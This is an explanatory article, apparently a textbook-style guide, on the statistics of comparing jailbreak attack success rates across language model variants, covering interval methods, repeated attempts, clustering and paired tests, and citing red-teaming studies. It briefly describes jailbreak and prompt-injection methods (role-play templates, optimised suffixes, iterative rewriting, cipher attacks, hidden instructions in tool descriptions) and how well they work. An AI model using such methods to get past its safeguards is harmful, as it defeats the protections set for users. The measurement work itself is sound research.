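# Statistical design for comparing attack success rates across many language model variants

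## What does an experiment on attack success across model variants consist of?

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for building a weapon or help with a fraud, but the refusals are not reliable. Rewording the request, framing it as fiction or adding a string of odd characters after it can get a model to comply. Security researchers call such an input a jailbreak. They attack models to find these weaknesses, which they call red teaming, and usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked.

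Statistical design matters when someone wants to compare attack success rates. A developer may want to know whether a safety fine-tune (a further round of training on a finished model) made a model harder to attack. A researcher may suspect that an attack works much better on small models than on large ones. Both need to compare rates that each contain some error. Designing the experiment means deciding in advance which models to attack, with which requests, how many times and under what settings, and how to distinguish a real difference from sampling error.

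### A running example

In a hypothetical experiment with invented numbers, a team has access to four model families, A, B, C and D. Models in a family share a developer and an origin, so they tend to resemble each other. Each family has three variants, or specific versions of the model, which might differ in size, fine-tuning, or whether they reason at length before answering. The variants are labeled A1, A2, A3 and so on up to D3.

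The team has written 200 base prompts, each a single harmful request. Every base prompt goes to every variant under two attack conditions. In the first, the variant receives the plain request. In the second, it receives the request inside one fixed attack template, which is a block of text, such as a role-play scene, with a gap for the request.

A trial is one attack prompt sent once to one model. A judge records a 1 if the response counts as a success and a 0 if it doesn't. The judge may be a person, a rule such as a list of refusal phrases, or another language model. All trials of one variant under one attack condition form a cell. For example, an experiment with 12 variants, two conditions and 200 trials per cell has 24 cells and 4,800 trials. The raw data are a table with one row per trial, giving the base prompt, the variant, its family, the condition and the 0 or 1.

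### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose that 60 of A1's 200 trials with the template succeed. The 30% success rate estimates an underlying probability that nobody observes directly, and chance affects the estimate in two ways. First, a language model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw (a setting called temperature controls how random), so the same request can fail now and succeed a minute later. Second, the 200 requests are only some of those the team could have written. For this reason, the US standards agency NIST separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". The trade outlet Executive Gov summarises the first as performance on a fixed set of questions and the second as performance across a broader population of similar ones. The team's estimate is less uncertain if it covers only those 200 requests than if it covers harmful requests in general.

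The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the underlying probability if the experiment were repeated many times. For 60 successes in 200 trials, it is about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true probability in 95% of those repetitions. Here it runs from roughly 24% to 36%.

A significance test starts from the supposition that there is no difference between, say, two variants, and computes how often chance alone would then produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data. That frequency is the P value, and by convention a result is "statistically significant" when P falls below 5%. People misread these quantities all the time. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found the same errors again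 and again, even among people with advanced statistical training. One is the belief that a significant effect must be a large one. (With enough trials, a difference of half a percentage point becomes significant.)

A non-significant result doesn't prove that two models are equally safe, because the experiment may have had too little power to detect a difference. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated true size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power and, before starting, calculate how many prompts they need to reach it.

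Two kinds of effect come up in these experiments. A main effect is the change in success that a factor causes, averaged over the levels of the other factors. An interaction is the amount by which that change differs between models. Four invented success rates are enough to show both:

| Variant | Plain request | Template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| B1 | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

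The template raises success by 20 points on A1 and by 10 on B1, so its main effect over these two variants is the average, 15 points. The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 20 − 10 = 10 points. If both variants had gained 15 points, the main effect would be the same and the interaction would be zero.

In real data, an interaction can be much larger than the main effect. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 models working as agents that could call software tools. They placed a byte-identical hidden instruction in either a tool's output or its description. Moving the instruction from the output to the description raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% on Gemini-3-Flash and lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% on GPT-4.1. The average change across these two models is an increase of about 9 points, which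 describes neither model, while the interaction, the difference between their changes, is about 114 points. Across all 13 models, success averaged 37.5% for tool outputs and 31.5% for descriptions, which looks like a modest main effect.

Sakib and colleagues also found that 35 of 78 pairs of models changed order between the two placements. This is weaker evidence than the large swings, because a small change in rate can reverse the order of two models with nearly equal rates. Testing tool outputs alone understated the worse of a model's two rates by 9.1 points on average, but the median was only 1.4 points, and two models account for much of the average.

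### What a success rate estimates

So far the underlying probability has had no definition beyond "whatever the estimate estimates". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons go wrong at exactly this point. On their account a success rate is an estimate of a quantity that a threat model fixes. The threat model has three components: a criterion for which responses count as undesirable, a distribution over the harmful goals that an attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access. One must also say how single attempts add up to success on a goal. For a cell of the running example the quantity would be

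α(v, c) = Pr[ one response of variant v to request P, under condition c, meets the success criterion ],

where P is a random draw from the population of harmful requests. The 200 base prompts stand in for that population and the judge stands in for the criterion.

Two conditions together are then enough for a meaningful comparison. The first, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying quantities would make sense even if we knew them exactly. The second, measurement validity, is that the observed rates measure those quantities well. They illustrate the first with a medical example. A new treatment is not better just because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. A larger trial would not help, because it would only estimate the same two mismatched survival rates more precisely.

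Validity can fail because of the prompts as well as the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the 160 "harmful" requests in an earlier benchmark by Chu and colleagues. One was a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they found only one whose answer would clearly violate the policy in question. A model with a high attack success rate on such a test set may just be giving helpful answers to acceptable requests.

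### Success over repeated attempts

The commonest breach of conceptual coherence is an unequal number of attempts. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 1% and K = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even though the model is no weaker than it was at the first attempt. An author would therefore report an attack success rate of 63% for this model when counting a request as broken if any of 100 responses succeeds, but 1% when taking only one response.

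Chouldechova and colleagues found a published case close to this. Huang and colleagues had compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with an older one called GCG on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. GCG searches for a suffix to add to the request, and they took one response to the final version. Generation Exploitation varies the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks its words. For this attack they collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and submitted the most promising one to the judge. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

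The 89% could come from the decoding settings, the 392 tries, or both. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% across nearly all the settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. In another test, they sent a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the benchmark by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on that model. The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a new attack that gets 50 tries needs a baseline with the same number of tries.

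The formula holds for a single request but not for an average over requests that differ in difficulty, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. If half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts, the average is again 1%, but only 43% of the requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, compared with the 63% given by the formula. The success rate at large K depends on how the success probabilities vary across requests, and especially on how many are close to zero.

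Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model that spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If α and β are its two shape parameters, the success rate within N attempts is, for large N, approximately

1 − C · N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. A small α means that many requests sit near zero, and then the remaining failures disappear slowly. The researchers made 100 attempts per request and predicted the rate at 1,000. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate missed by 12.0 points on average; their best estimator missed by 1.7. The simple method has an obvious weakness here, since a request with no success in 100 attempts gets an estimated probability of zero and can never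 succeed in the prediction.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request did worse than a trained suffix generator at one attempt, but better at 15. Neither number is the correct one, though NIST notes, writing about attacks on agents, that testing over multiple attempts may give more realistic results, and an attacker who can automate the process is unlikely to stop at one. An experiment has to allow the same number of attempts for everything it compares, and the paper has to state that number.

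In a recent study by Nguyen and colleagues, the ranking of two attacks reversed when the number of responses allowed per request changed. The researchers ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 requests for each. On Vicuna, an attack called DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. A rewriting attack succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds per request, for up to 25 responses. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses per request and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

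A 32-point lead for one attack had become a 50-point lead for the other. The number of responses may not be the only cause, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and each revision builds on the one before. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete runs and do not claim statistical significance. With 50 requests, the choice of requests would not usually produce gaps this wide by chance, but rerunning the search may well give a different result, and nobody measured how much the results vary between runs. The reversal is between two attacks on one model, and Nguyen and colleagues report no reversal in the overall ordering of the three models.

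### Crossed designs

The running example is a crossed design, in which the team tests every variant under every attack condition on every base prompt. (Variants are not crossed with families, since A2 exists only in family A.) If the team had sent plain requests to families A and B and the template to C and D, it could not tell the effect of the template from a difference between the families. If each variant had received its own 200 requests, a high attack success rate might only mean that those requests were easy. With all 24 cells filled, the team can compute the template's effect for each variant and compare the effects to check for an interaction.

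The same reasoning applies to everything else that changes the rate. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran an attack called PAIR on the model Mistral-7B. In PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the request. With one of PAIR's three standard instruction templates, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests after one round and 69% after three. After three rounds, the rate ranged from 53% to 69% depending on the template. Another attack on the same model, which teaches the model a cipher and then makes the request in that cipher, ranged from 0% to 81% across 36 settings. A study that ran three rounds on A1 and one round on B1 could therefore report a gap of 45 percentage points between two equally vulnerable variants.

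The settings of the model under attack need the same care, though it is sometimes hard to keep them identical across models. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at temperature 0.8 and Qwen3 at 0.6, and other sampling settings also differed. This is defensible if each model runs as people would actually use it, but the experiment then compares models together with their settings, so Nguyen and colleagues do not claim to know why Vicuna was the weakest. Sakib and colleagues came closer to equal settings, using temperature zero and the same test of success for all 13 models.

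The judge should also be the same for every variant, although a shared judge can still make different errors on different models. Similarly, identical prompts may not measure the same thing in every variant. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a system whose developers added the benchmark to its training data between two versions.

### Fixed and adapted attacks

In the running example, the team chose its template before the experiment and sends it unchanged to all twelve variants. Many other attacks, such as GCG and PAIR, adjust their text to a model's behaviour, often separately for each request, so A1 and B1 would receive different attacks.

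A fixed template measures how the variants respond to one particular text. It suits questions about that text, such as whether a fine-tune made the model more resistant to it, and it gives clean comparisons because only the variant changes. It is a poor measure of how safe a variant is against an attacker who adapts, because a developer may have trained the variant to refuse a well-known template that would work again if slightly reworded. Sakib and colleagues cite a long line of work in which fixed attacks made systems look substantially more secure than they were, and NIST concludes from its own experiments on agents that evaluations need to be adaptive. Fixed and adaptive attacks can also rank variants differently without either ranking disproving the other.

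A transfer attack falls between these two. Somebody optimises it against one model and then uses it on others. If the team had tuned its template on A1, then A1 would face a direct attack and the other eleven variants a transferred one. These are different quantities by the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, so A1's rate would not be comparable with the rest. The tuning might also raise the rates for A2 and A3 if they inherited the same weakness as A1 from a common origin. The team avoids the problem by using a template that nobody tuned on any of the twelve.

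In adapted attacks, the text differs between variants, so the team has to hold the procedure constant: the attacking model, the number of searches and rounds, and the stopping rule. The base prompts still match across variants. The budget becomes harder to define because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, two attacks that draw the same number of responses from the target can differ greatly in the computation they use elsewhere. The search also adds its own random variation, and measuring it requires running the whole attack more than once on the same request.

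## How precisely do a limited number of trials fix one attack success rate?

The range of 24% to 36% for A1's 60 successes in 200 trials comes from the Wald interval, the formula in most introductory textbooks. It works well for 200 trials and a rate near 30%. Attack studies often have fewer trials and rates close to 0% or 100%, and the interval can be very inaccurate under those conditions.

### The textbook interval

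Suppose that each trial succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. One trial then has variance p(1 − p), and the success rate over n trials, written p̂, has variance p(1 − p)/n. By the central limit theorem, p̂ roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around p when n is large, so it lands within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Nobody knows p, so the Wald method uses p̂ in its place to calculate the standard error:

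p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

In a hypothetical pilot run on variant C1 with 50 of the base prompts, none of the plain requests succeed and 10 of the template versions do. For the template, the formula gives 20% ± 11.1 points, or 8.9% to 31.1%. For the plain requests, p̂ is 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. That interval implies that no plain request can ever break C1, which 50 refusals can't prove. One success in 50 gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates, and the lower limit stays below zero for up to three successes.

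The problem also occurs with less extreme results. The coverage of a method is the share of repeated experiments in which its interval contains the true probability. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of Wald intervals and found that it can change sharply with small changes in the true rate or the number of trials. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%. With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592.

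Coverage drops from 591 to 592 trials, even though the extra trial adds information, because the intervals from experiments with exactly one success stop including the true rate of 0.5%. After one success in n trials, the upper limit is about 2.96/n, which is just above 0.5% for 591 trials and just below it for 592. About 15% of experiments with 592 trials have exactly one success.

Textbooks usually restrict when the formula can be used, for example to cases where np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that this isn't enough. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both quantities equal 20, but coverage is only 91.9%.

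### The Wilson interval

In 1927, E. B. Wilson published an interval that doesn't put p̂ into the standard error. One takes each candidate value of p in turn and tests whether the data are compatible with it, using the standard error that this candidate implies. This is the score test. The interval consists of all the candidates that the test doesn't reject, which are the values of p with

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n).

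Squaring both sides and collecting terms gives

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0,

and the two roots of this quadratic are the limits of the interval:

(np̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

The first fraction is the centre of the interval. Since np̂ is the number of successes and z² is about 3.84, the centre equals the success rate after adding 1.92 imaginary successes and 1.92 failures. This pulls it towards 50%, strongly in a small sample and hardly at all in a large one. The term np̂(1 − p̂) under the root is the estimated variance of the number of successes. The extra z²/4, about 0.96, keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width when every trial fails or succeeds.

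For C1's 0 successes in 50, the centre and the half-width are both 1.92/53.84, or 3.57%, so the interval runs from 0% to 7.1%. If the true rate were at that upper limit, the standard error would be 3.6 points, and the observed 0% would be exactly 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. For the template's 10 successes in 50, the centre is 11.92/53.84, or 22.1%, and the half-width is 10.9 points, so the interval runs from 11.2% to 33.0% and extends further above the observed 20% than below it.

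In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that accept images as well as text, the best attack on Gemini-3.5-Flash succeeded in 85 of 100 trials. The same calculation gives a centre of 86.92/103.84, or 83.7%, and a half-width of 7.0 points. The resulting interval, 76.7% to 90.7%, matches the one in the paper.

Wilson's interval is also unreliable at some very low rates. One success in 50 trials gives a range of 0.35% to 10.5%. If the true rate is slightly below 0.35%, about 16% of experiments will produce at least one success, and all of their intervals will miss the true rate. Brown and colleagues calculate that coverage falls to 83.8% at such points, however large the number of trials n is, and they suggest a smaller lower limit of 0.051/n after a single success. This matters for well-defended models, whose true rates may well be this low. The lower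 limit causes these misses, while safety teams usually care about the upper limit.

### When no attack succeeds

When no attack succeeds, a quick rule gives an upper limit on the success rate without an interval formula. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication, for series of more than 30 patients. For C1's 50 refusals, the rule gives an upper limit of 6%.

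The Wilson interval gave an upper limit of 7.1% for the same data. The rule of three gives a lower figure because it is a one-sided bound, which allows a 5% risk that the true rate is above it. A two-sided 95% interval normally allows only 2.5% for that, and replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the exact expression also gives 7.1%. Either method is fine, but using 3/n for the models with no successes and two-sided intervals for the rest applies different standards to the two groups.

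Even 200 refusals in 200 trials are consistent with a success rate as high as 1.5%, which is enough for an attacker who can make many attempts to succeed. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% would require 3,000 independent trials without a success.

### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true success rate p at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value of p at which a result at least as low has a probability of 2.5%. Coverage is never below 95%, which is why people call the interval exact. But coverage is often well above 95%, so the interval is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless someone strictly requires the guarantee.

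A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes what someone believes about p before seeing the data. The uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, it becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), from the same family that Feng and colleagues used for the spread of request difficulty. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, p has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval, which is how people often misinterpret a confidence interval.

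| Method | 0 successes in 50 | 10 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 8.9% to 31.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 7.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 7.1% | 10.0% to 33.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 11.3% to 33.1% |

Apart from Wald, the methods nearly agree here, so the choice among them is unlikely to change a conclusion about C1. The prior can matter more when there are no successes. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both standard choices that are supposed to be neutral, but for 0 successes in 30 trials, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 11.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%, gives 8.0%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and argues for a prior that openly includes what people already know. That is sensible for a private decision, but in a comparison of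 models from rival developers, each side could object to the other's prior.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. For 0/1 outcomes, their interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) is the Wald interval. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). They measured each method's coverage, which is how often its interval contained the true rate. Five repetitions with new random numbers gave almost identical coverage.

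With 100 trials, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are based on the spread of results from repeatedly resampling the observed trials with replacement, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage even in small datasets, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide.

The comparison may have favoured the Bayesian method, because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested some fixed rates and rates drawn from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide in small samples, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the Wald intervals. A more serious limitation for attack studies is that results averaged over all rates from 0% to 100% are a poor guide to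 any single rate near zero, where Brown and colleagues found the worst behaviour.

Bowyer and colleagues call the Wald interval's performance a fairly catastrophic failure, which seems strong for 100 trials. If coverage were 92.5% in all 24 cells of the running example, an average of 1.8 intervals would miss the true rate, compared with 1.2 at the intended 95%. For A1's 60 successes in 200 trials, the limits of the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by less than half a percentage point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, and the two papers don't really disagree about tests with thousands of questions. But the Wilson interval takes one line of code, so there is little reason to debate whether 200 trials are enough for Wald. The precision of each cell's rate depends on that cell's 200 trials, not on the total of 4,800.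 If the team splits its prompts into ten types of harm, each rate may rest on only 20 trials.

### What the intervals assume

These formulas all assume a fixed number of independent trials, each with the same success probability. If someone stops testing at the first success, the number of trials is not fixed, and the formulas do not apply without modification.

All trials have the same probability of success if each prompt gets one response and the prompts are a random sample of the population, even though some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. Each trial then picks a prompt at random and samples a response, so its probability of success is the average over the population. The random sampling assumption is harder to defend, because the team wrote its 200 prompts by hand. At best, the interval applies to an imaginary population of requests that the same team might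 have written. The interval is also calculated as if the judge's verdicts were correct, so more trials don't remove a judge's systematic errors.

### Repeated responses to the same prompt

Suppose the pilot on C1 collects ten responses to each of the 50 template prompts, and 100 of the 500 succeed. Putting n = 500 into Wilson's formula gives an interval of 16.7% to 23.7%, which is far too narrow for a claim about harmful requests in general. A request that succeeded on the first try will probably succeed again, so a second response to it adds less information than a response to a new request.

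The correlation r between two responses to the same prompt measures this. It is 0 if all prompts are equally difficult and 1 if each prompt always succeeds or always fails. With m prompts and K responses to each, every response contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and a covariance of r · p(1 − p) with each of the K − 1 other responses to its prompt. The variance of the success rate is therefore

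p(1 − p)/(mK) · [1 + (K − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the number of independent trials that would be equally precise. If r is 0.5, the design effect for C1 is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 500 responses are worth about 91 independent trials. Wilson's formula with n = 91 gives an approximate interval of 13% to 29%. The repeats do help, because one response to each of the 50 prompts gave 11.2% to 33.0%, but even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 50/0.5 = 100 independent trials. (How to divide a budget between prompts and repeats is a question for the planning stage.)

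The value of r depends on the model and its settings. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same response each time, so r is close to 1 and repeats add almost no information. If the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in one of Miller's examples, r is one third. If half the prompts never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts, r is about 0.01.

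Whether the correction applies also depends on the claim. A claim about C1's success rate on only these 50 prompts, which NIST would call benchmark accuracy, doesn't need it, and the interval for 500 independent trials is, if anything, slightly too wide. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper about randomness in jailbreak results, calculates Wilson intervals with n = 5,000, from 1,000 prompts and five random seeds per prompt. Those intervals suit a claim about those 1,000 prompts. For a claim about requests in general, an r of 0.5 would make the 5,000 runs equivalent to about 1,667 independent ones, and the interval would have to be about 1.7 times as wide.

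### Clustered standard errors and resampling

The team doesn't have to guess r. A clustered standard error estimates the effect of the correlation directly from the data. For each prompt, one adds up the deviations of its responses from the overall success rate. If a prompt succeeded 9 times out of 10 when the overall rate is 20%, this sum is 9 − 2 = 7. The standard error is then

√(sum of the squared totals over all prompts) / (mK).

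Deviations in the same direction build up within a prompt before the squaring, so correlated responses produce a larger standard error.

Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models on general benchmarks, where the clusters were related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to an r of about 0.28. On RACE-H, it was only 1.10. Attack prompts may be more or less correlated than these questions, and the ratios vary too much to assume a value safely.

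Another remedy is to bootstrap whole prompts. The team draws 50 prompts with replacement, keeps all ten responses to each, calculates the success rate and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those rates. The unit resampled should be the largest one whose parts depend on each other. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents that use software tools, resamples complete episodes when the actions within them are correlated, and whole tasks when several attacks share a task. In the running example, if 20 of the base prompts were rewordings of one phishing request, they would belong in one cluster.

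Both remedies fail if all 500 responses are refusals. Every deviation is then zero and every resample has a success rate of zero, so both intervals have zero width, as Wald's did. A safe alternative is to count only the 50 prompts as trials and report an upper limit of 7.1%. This limit holds for any r, because the probability that all ten responses to a prompt are refusals can't exceed the probability that the first one is.

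Clustered standard errors can also be too small when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues tested this on simulated datasets in which each cluster had its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. The amount of scatter varied between datasets, and a typical value corresponds to an r of about 0.5. In small samples, neither the ordinary nor the clustered intervals reached the intended coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached it at every sample size. This method draws 10,000 combinations of overall rate and scatter from the prior, weights each by how well it predicts the observed counts, and takes the interval from the weighted draws.

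The Bayesian model had an advantage here too, because the simulated scatter came from the distribution it assumed. Bowyer and colleagues got similar results in further tests that varied the overall rate, but they drew the scatter from that distribution even in the runs with a fixed overall rate. The result is good evidence against relying on clustered standard errors with a handful of prompts, and weaker evidence that this Bayesian model would do as well on real attacks. The problem should be much smaller with 200 prompts.

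### Overlapping intervals

Checking whether two variants' intervals overlap is not a reliable way to tell whether their success rates differ. With the template, 60 of 200 trials succeeded on A1 and, at B1's rate of 20%, 40 of 200 succeeded on B1. The Wilson intervals are 24.1% to 36.7% for A1 and 15.0% to 26.1% for B1. Many readers would take this overlap to mean that the difference could easily be chance.

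For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two rates. Here it is 4.3 points, so the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from 1.6 to 18.4 points and excludes zero. The P value is about 2%. Checking whether the two rates' 95% intervals overlap amounts to using SE_A + SE_B instead, which is always larger. When the standard errors are equal, the intervals separate only if P is below about 0.6%, so this check is much stricter than a 5% test.

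Clearly separate intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show whether there is one. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, the paper's attacks beat the older ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 44 to 61 points with completely separate intervals, which is convincing. On Gemini-3.5-Flash the lead was one point, 85% against 84%, and the paper urges caution because the intervals overlap. Caution is right, but a better reason for it is that the interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +11 points, treating the samples as independent.

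The mistake matters more when the effects are modest. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, found small changes in attack success from some lightweight defences. It treats the overlapping intervals as a sign of limited evidence for consistent improvement, while noting that they are not formal tests. The defences may do little, but overlap can't show that. When both conditions use the same test cases, their results are usually positively correlated, so an interval for the paired differences can be narrower still.

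## How are two models compared on the same prompts?

The interval of 1.6 to 18.4 points for the gap between A1 and B1 comes from treating their trials as two independent samples. But both variants received the same 200 base prompts. A paired comparison takes this into account and usually gives a narrower interval from the same data.

### Why shared prompts help

Some prompts succeed against almost every model and others against almost none. If both variants are tested on the same prompts and the set happens to be easy, both attack success rates will be too high, but the difference between them will change much less. With separate prompt sets, the measured difference would also reflect how much easier one set was than the other.

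Let A and B be the two models' outcomes on the same prompt, each 0 or 1. Over n prompts, the average difference has variance

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

The covariance is positive if the two models tend to succeed on the same prompts. It is zero if the models are tested on separate prompt sets, and the formula becomes the one for independent samples. Miller splits each outcome into the prompt's underlying success probability and the random remainder from drawing one response. The two models' remainders are independent, so the covariance comes entirely from the success probabilities. Pairing therefore helps to the extent that prompts with a high success probability for one model also have a high one for the other.

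When both models have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to their correlation. (For a correlation of 0.5, Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

Suppose that variants A2 and B2 both receive the 200 prompts inside the template, with these invented results:

| | B2 succeeds | B2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
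| A2 succeeds | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| A2 fails | 14 | 106 | 120 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

The attack succeeded on 40% of prompts against A2 and 32% against B2, so the variances of a single outcome are 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240 and 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.218. It succeeded against both variants on 25% of prompts, compared with the 0.40 × 0.32 = 12.8% expected if outcomes were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.122, and the correlation is 0.53. This covariance reduces the per-prompt variance of the difference from 0.458 to 0.214, and the standard error of the difference in success rates from 4.8 points to 3.3. Without shared prompts, each variant would need about 430 requests for the same precision.

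A correlation near 0.5 is realistic for general benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. This is the variance of one model alone, and independent samples would give twice as much. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired test, and by 8 in a paired test.

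Wang's data record right and wrong answers, not attack outcomes, and the rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where models did little better than guessing, their results were closer to independent. Two models trained against different kinds of harm might also overlap less in which requests they refuse. If two models tend to fail on opposite prompts, the covariance is negative and the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct interval.

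### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard significance test for such a table in 1947. Call its four counts a (both attacks succeed), b (only the one on A2), c (only the one on B2) and d (neither). The two success rates are (a + b)/n and (a + c)/n, so their difference is

(b − c)/n.

Only the discordant pairs, in which the attack succeeded against exactly one variant, can favour one variant over the other. The 50 prompts that broke both variants and the 106 that broke neither do not affect which has the higher attack success rate.

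If the true success rates are equal, a discordant pair is as likely to go one way as the other. Given that there are m = b + c of them, b then behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin, with mean m/2 and variance m/4. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives

z = (b − m/2) / (√m/2) = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The square of this, (b − c)²/(b + c), is McNemar's statistic, which roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For A2 and B2 it is 16²/44 = 5.82, and P is about 1.6%. The usual unpaired test on the same rates gives z = 1.67 and P of almost 10%, so ignoring the pairing would make a significant difference appear non-significant.

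Pairing raises z here because the variants tend to succeed on the same prompts. If their outcomes had been independent, about 93 pairs would have been discordant instead of 44, and z would have been 16/√93, or 1.66, almost the same as in the unpaired test.

Concordant pairs still affect the size of the difference. With 30 and 14 discordant pairs among 2,000 prompts, McNemar's test would give the same P value, but the difference would be 0.8 points instead of 8.

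When a model samples its responses, two runs on the same prompt can have different outcomes, so the 44 discordant prompts are not necessarily requests that one variant handles better than the other. If p is the model's attack success rate and r is the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, two runs of that model disagree on a share 2p(1 − p)(1 − r) of prompts. With p = 36% and r = 0.5, that is about 46 prompts in 200. The evidence for a difference between A2 and B2 is therefore the 30 to 14 split among the discordant prompts, not their total number.

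### Which version to use

The chi-squared version relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor for a small number of discordant pairs. The exact version uses the coin tosses directly. It adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one in the same direction, and doubles the sum:

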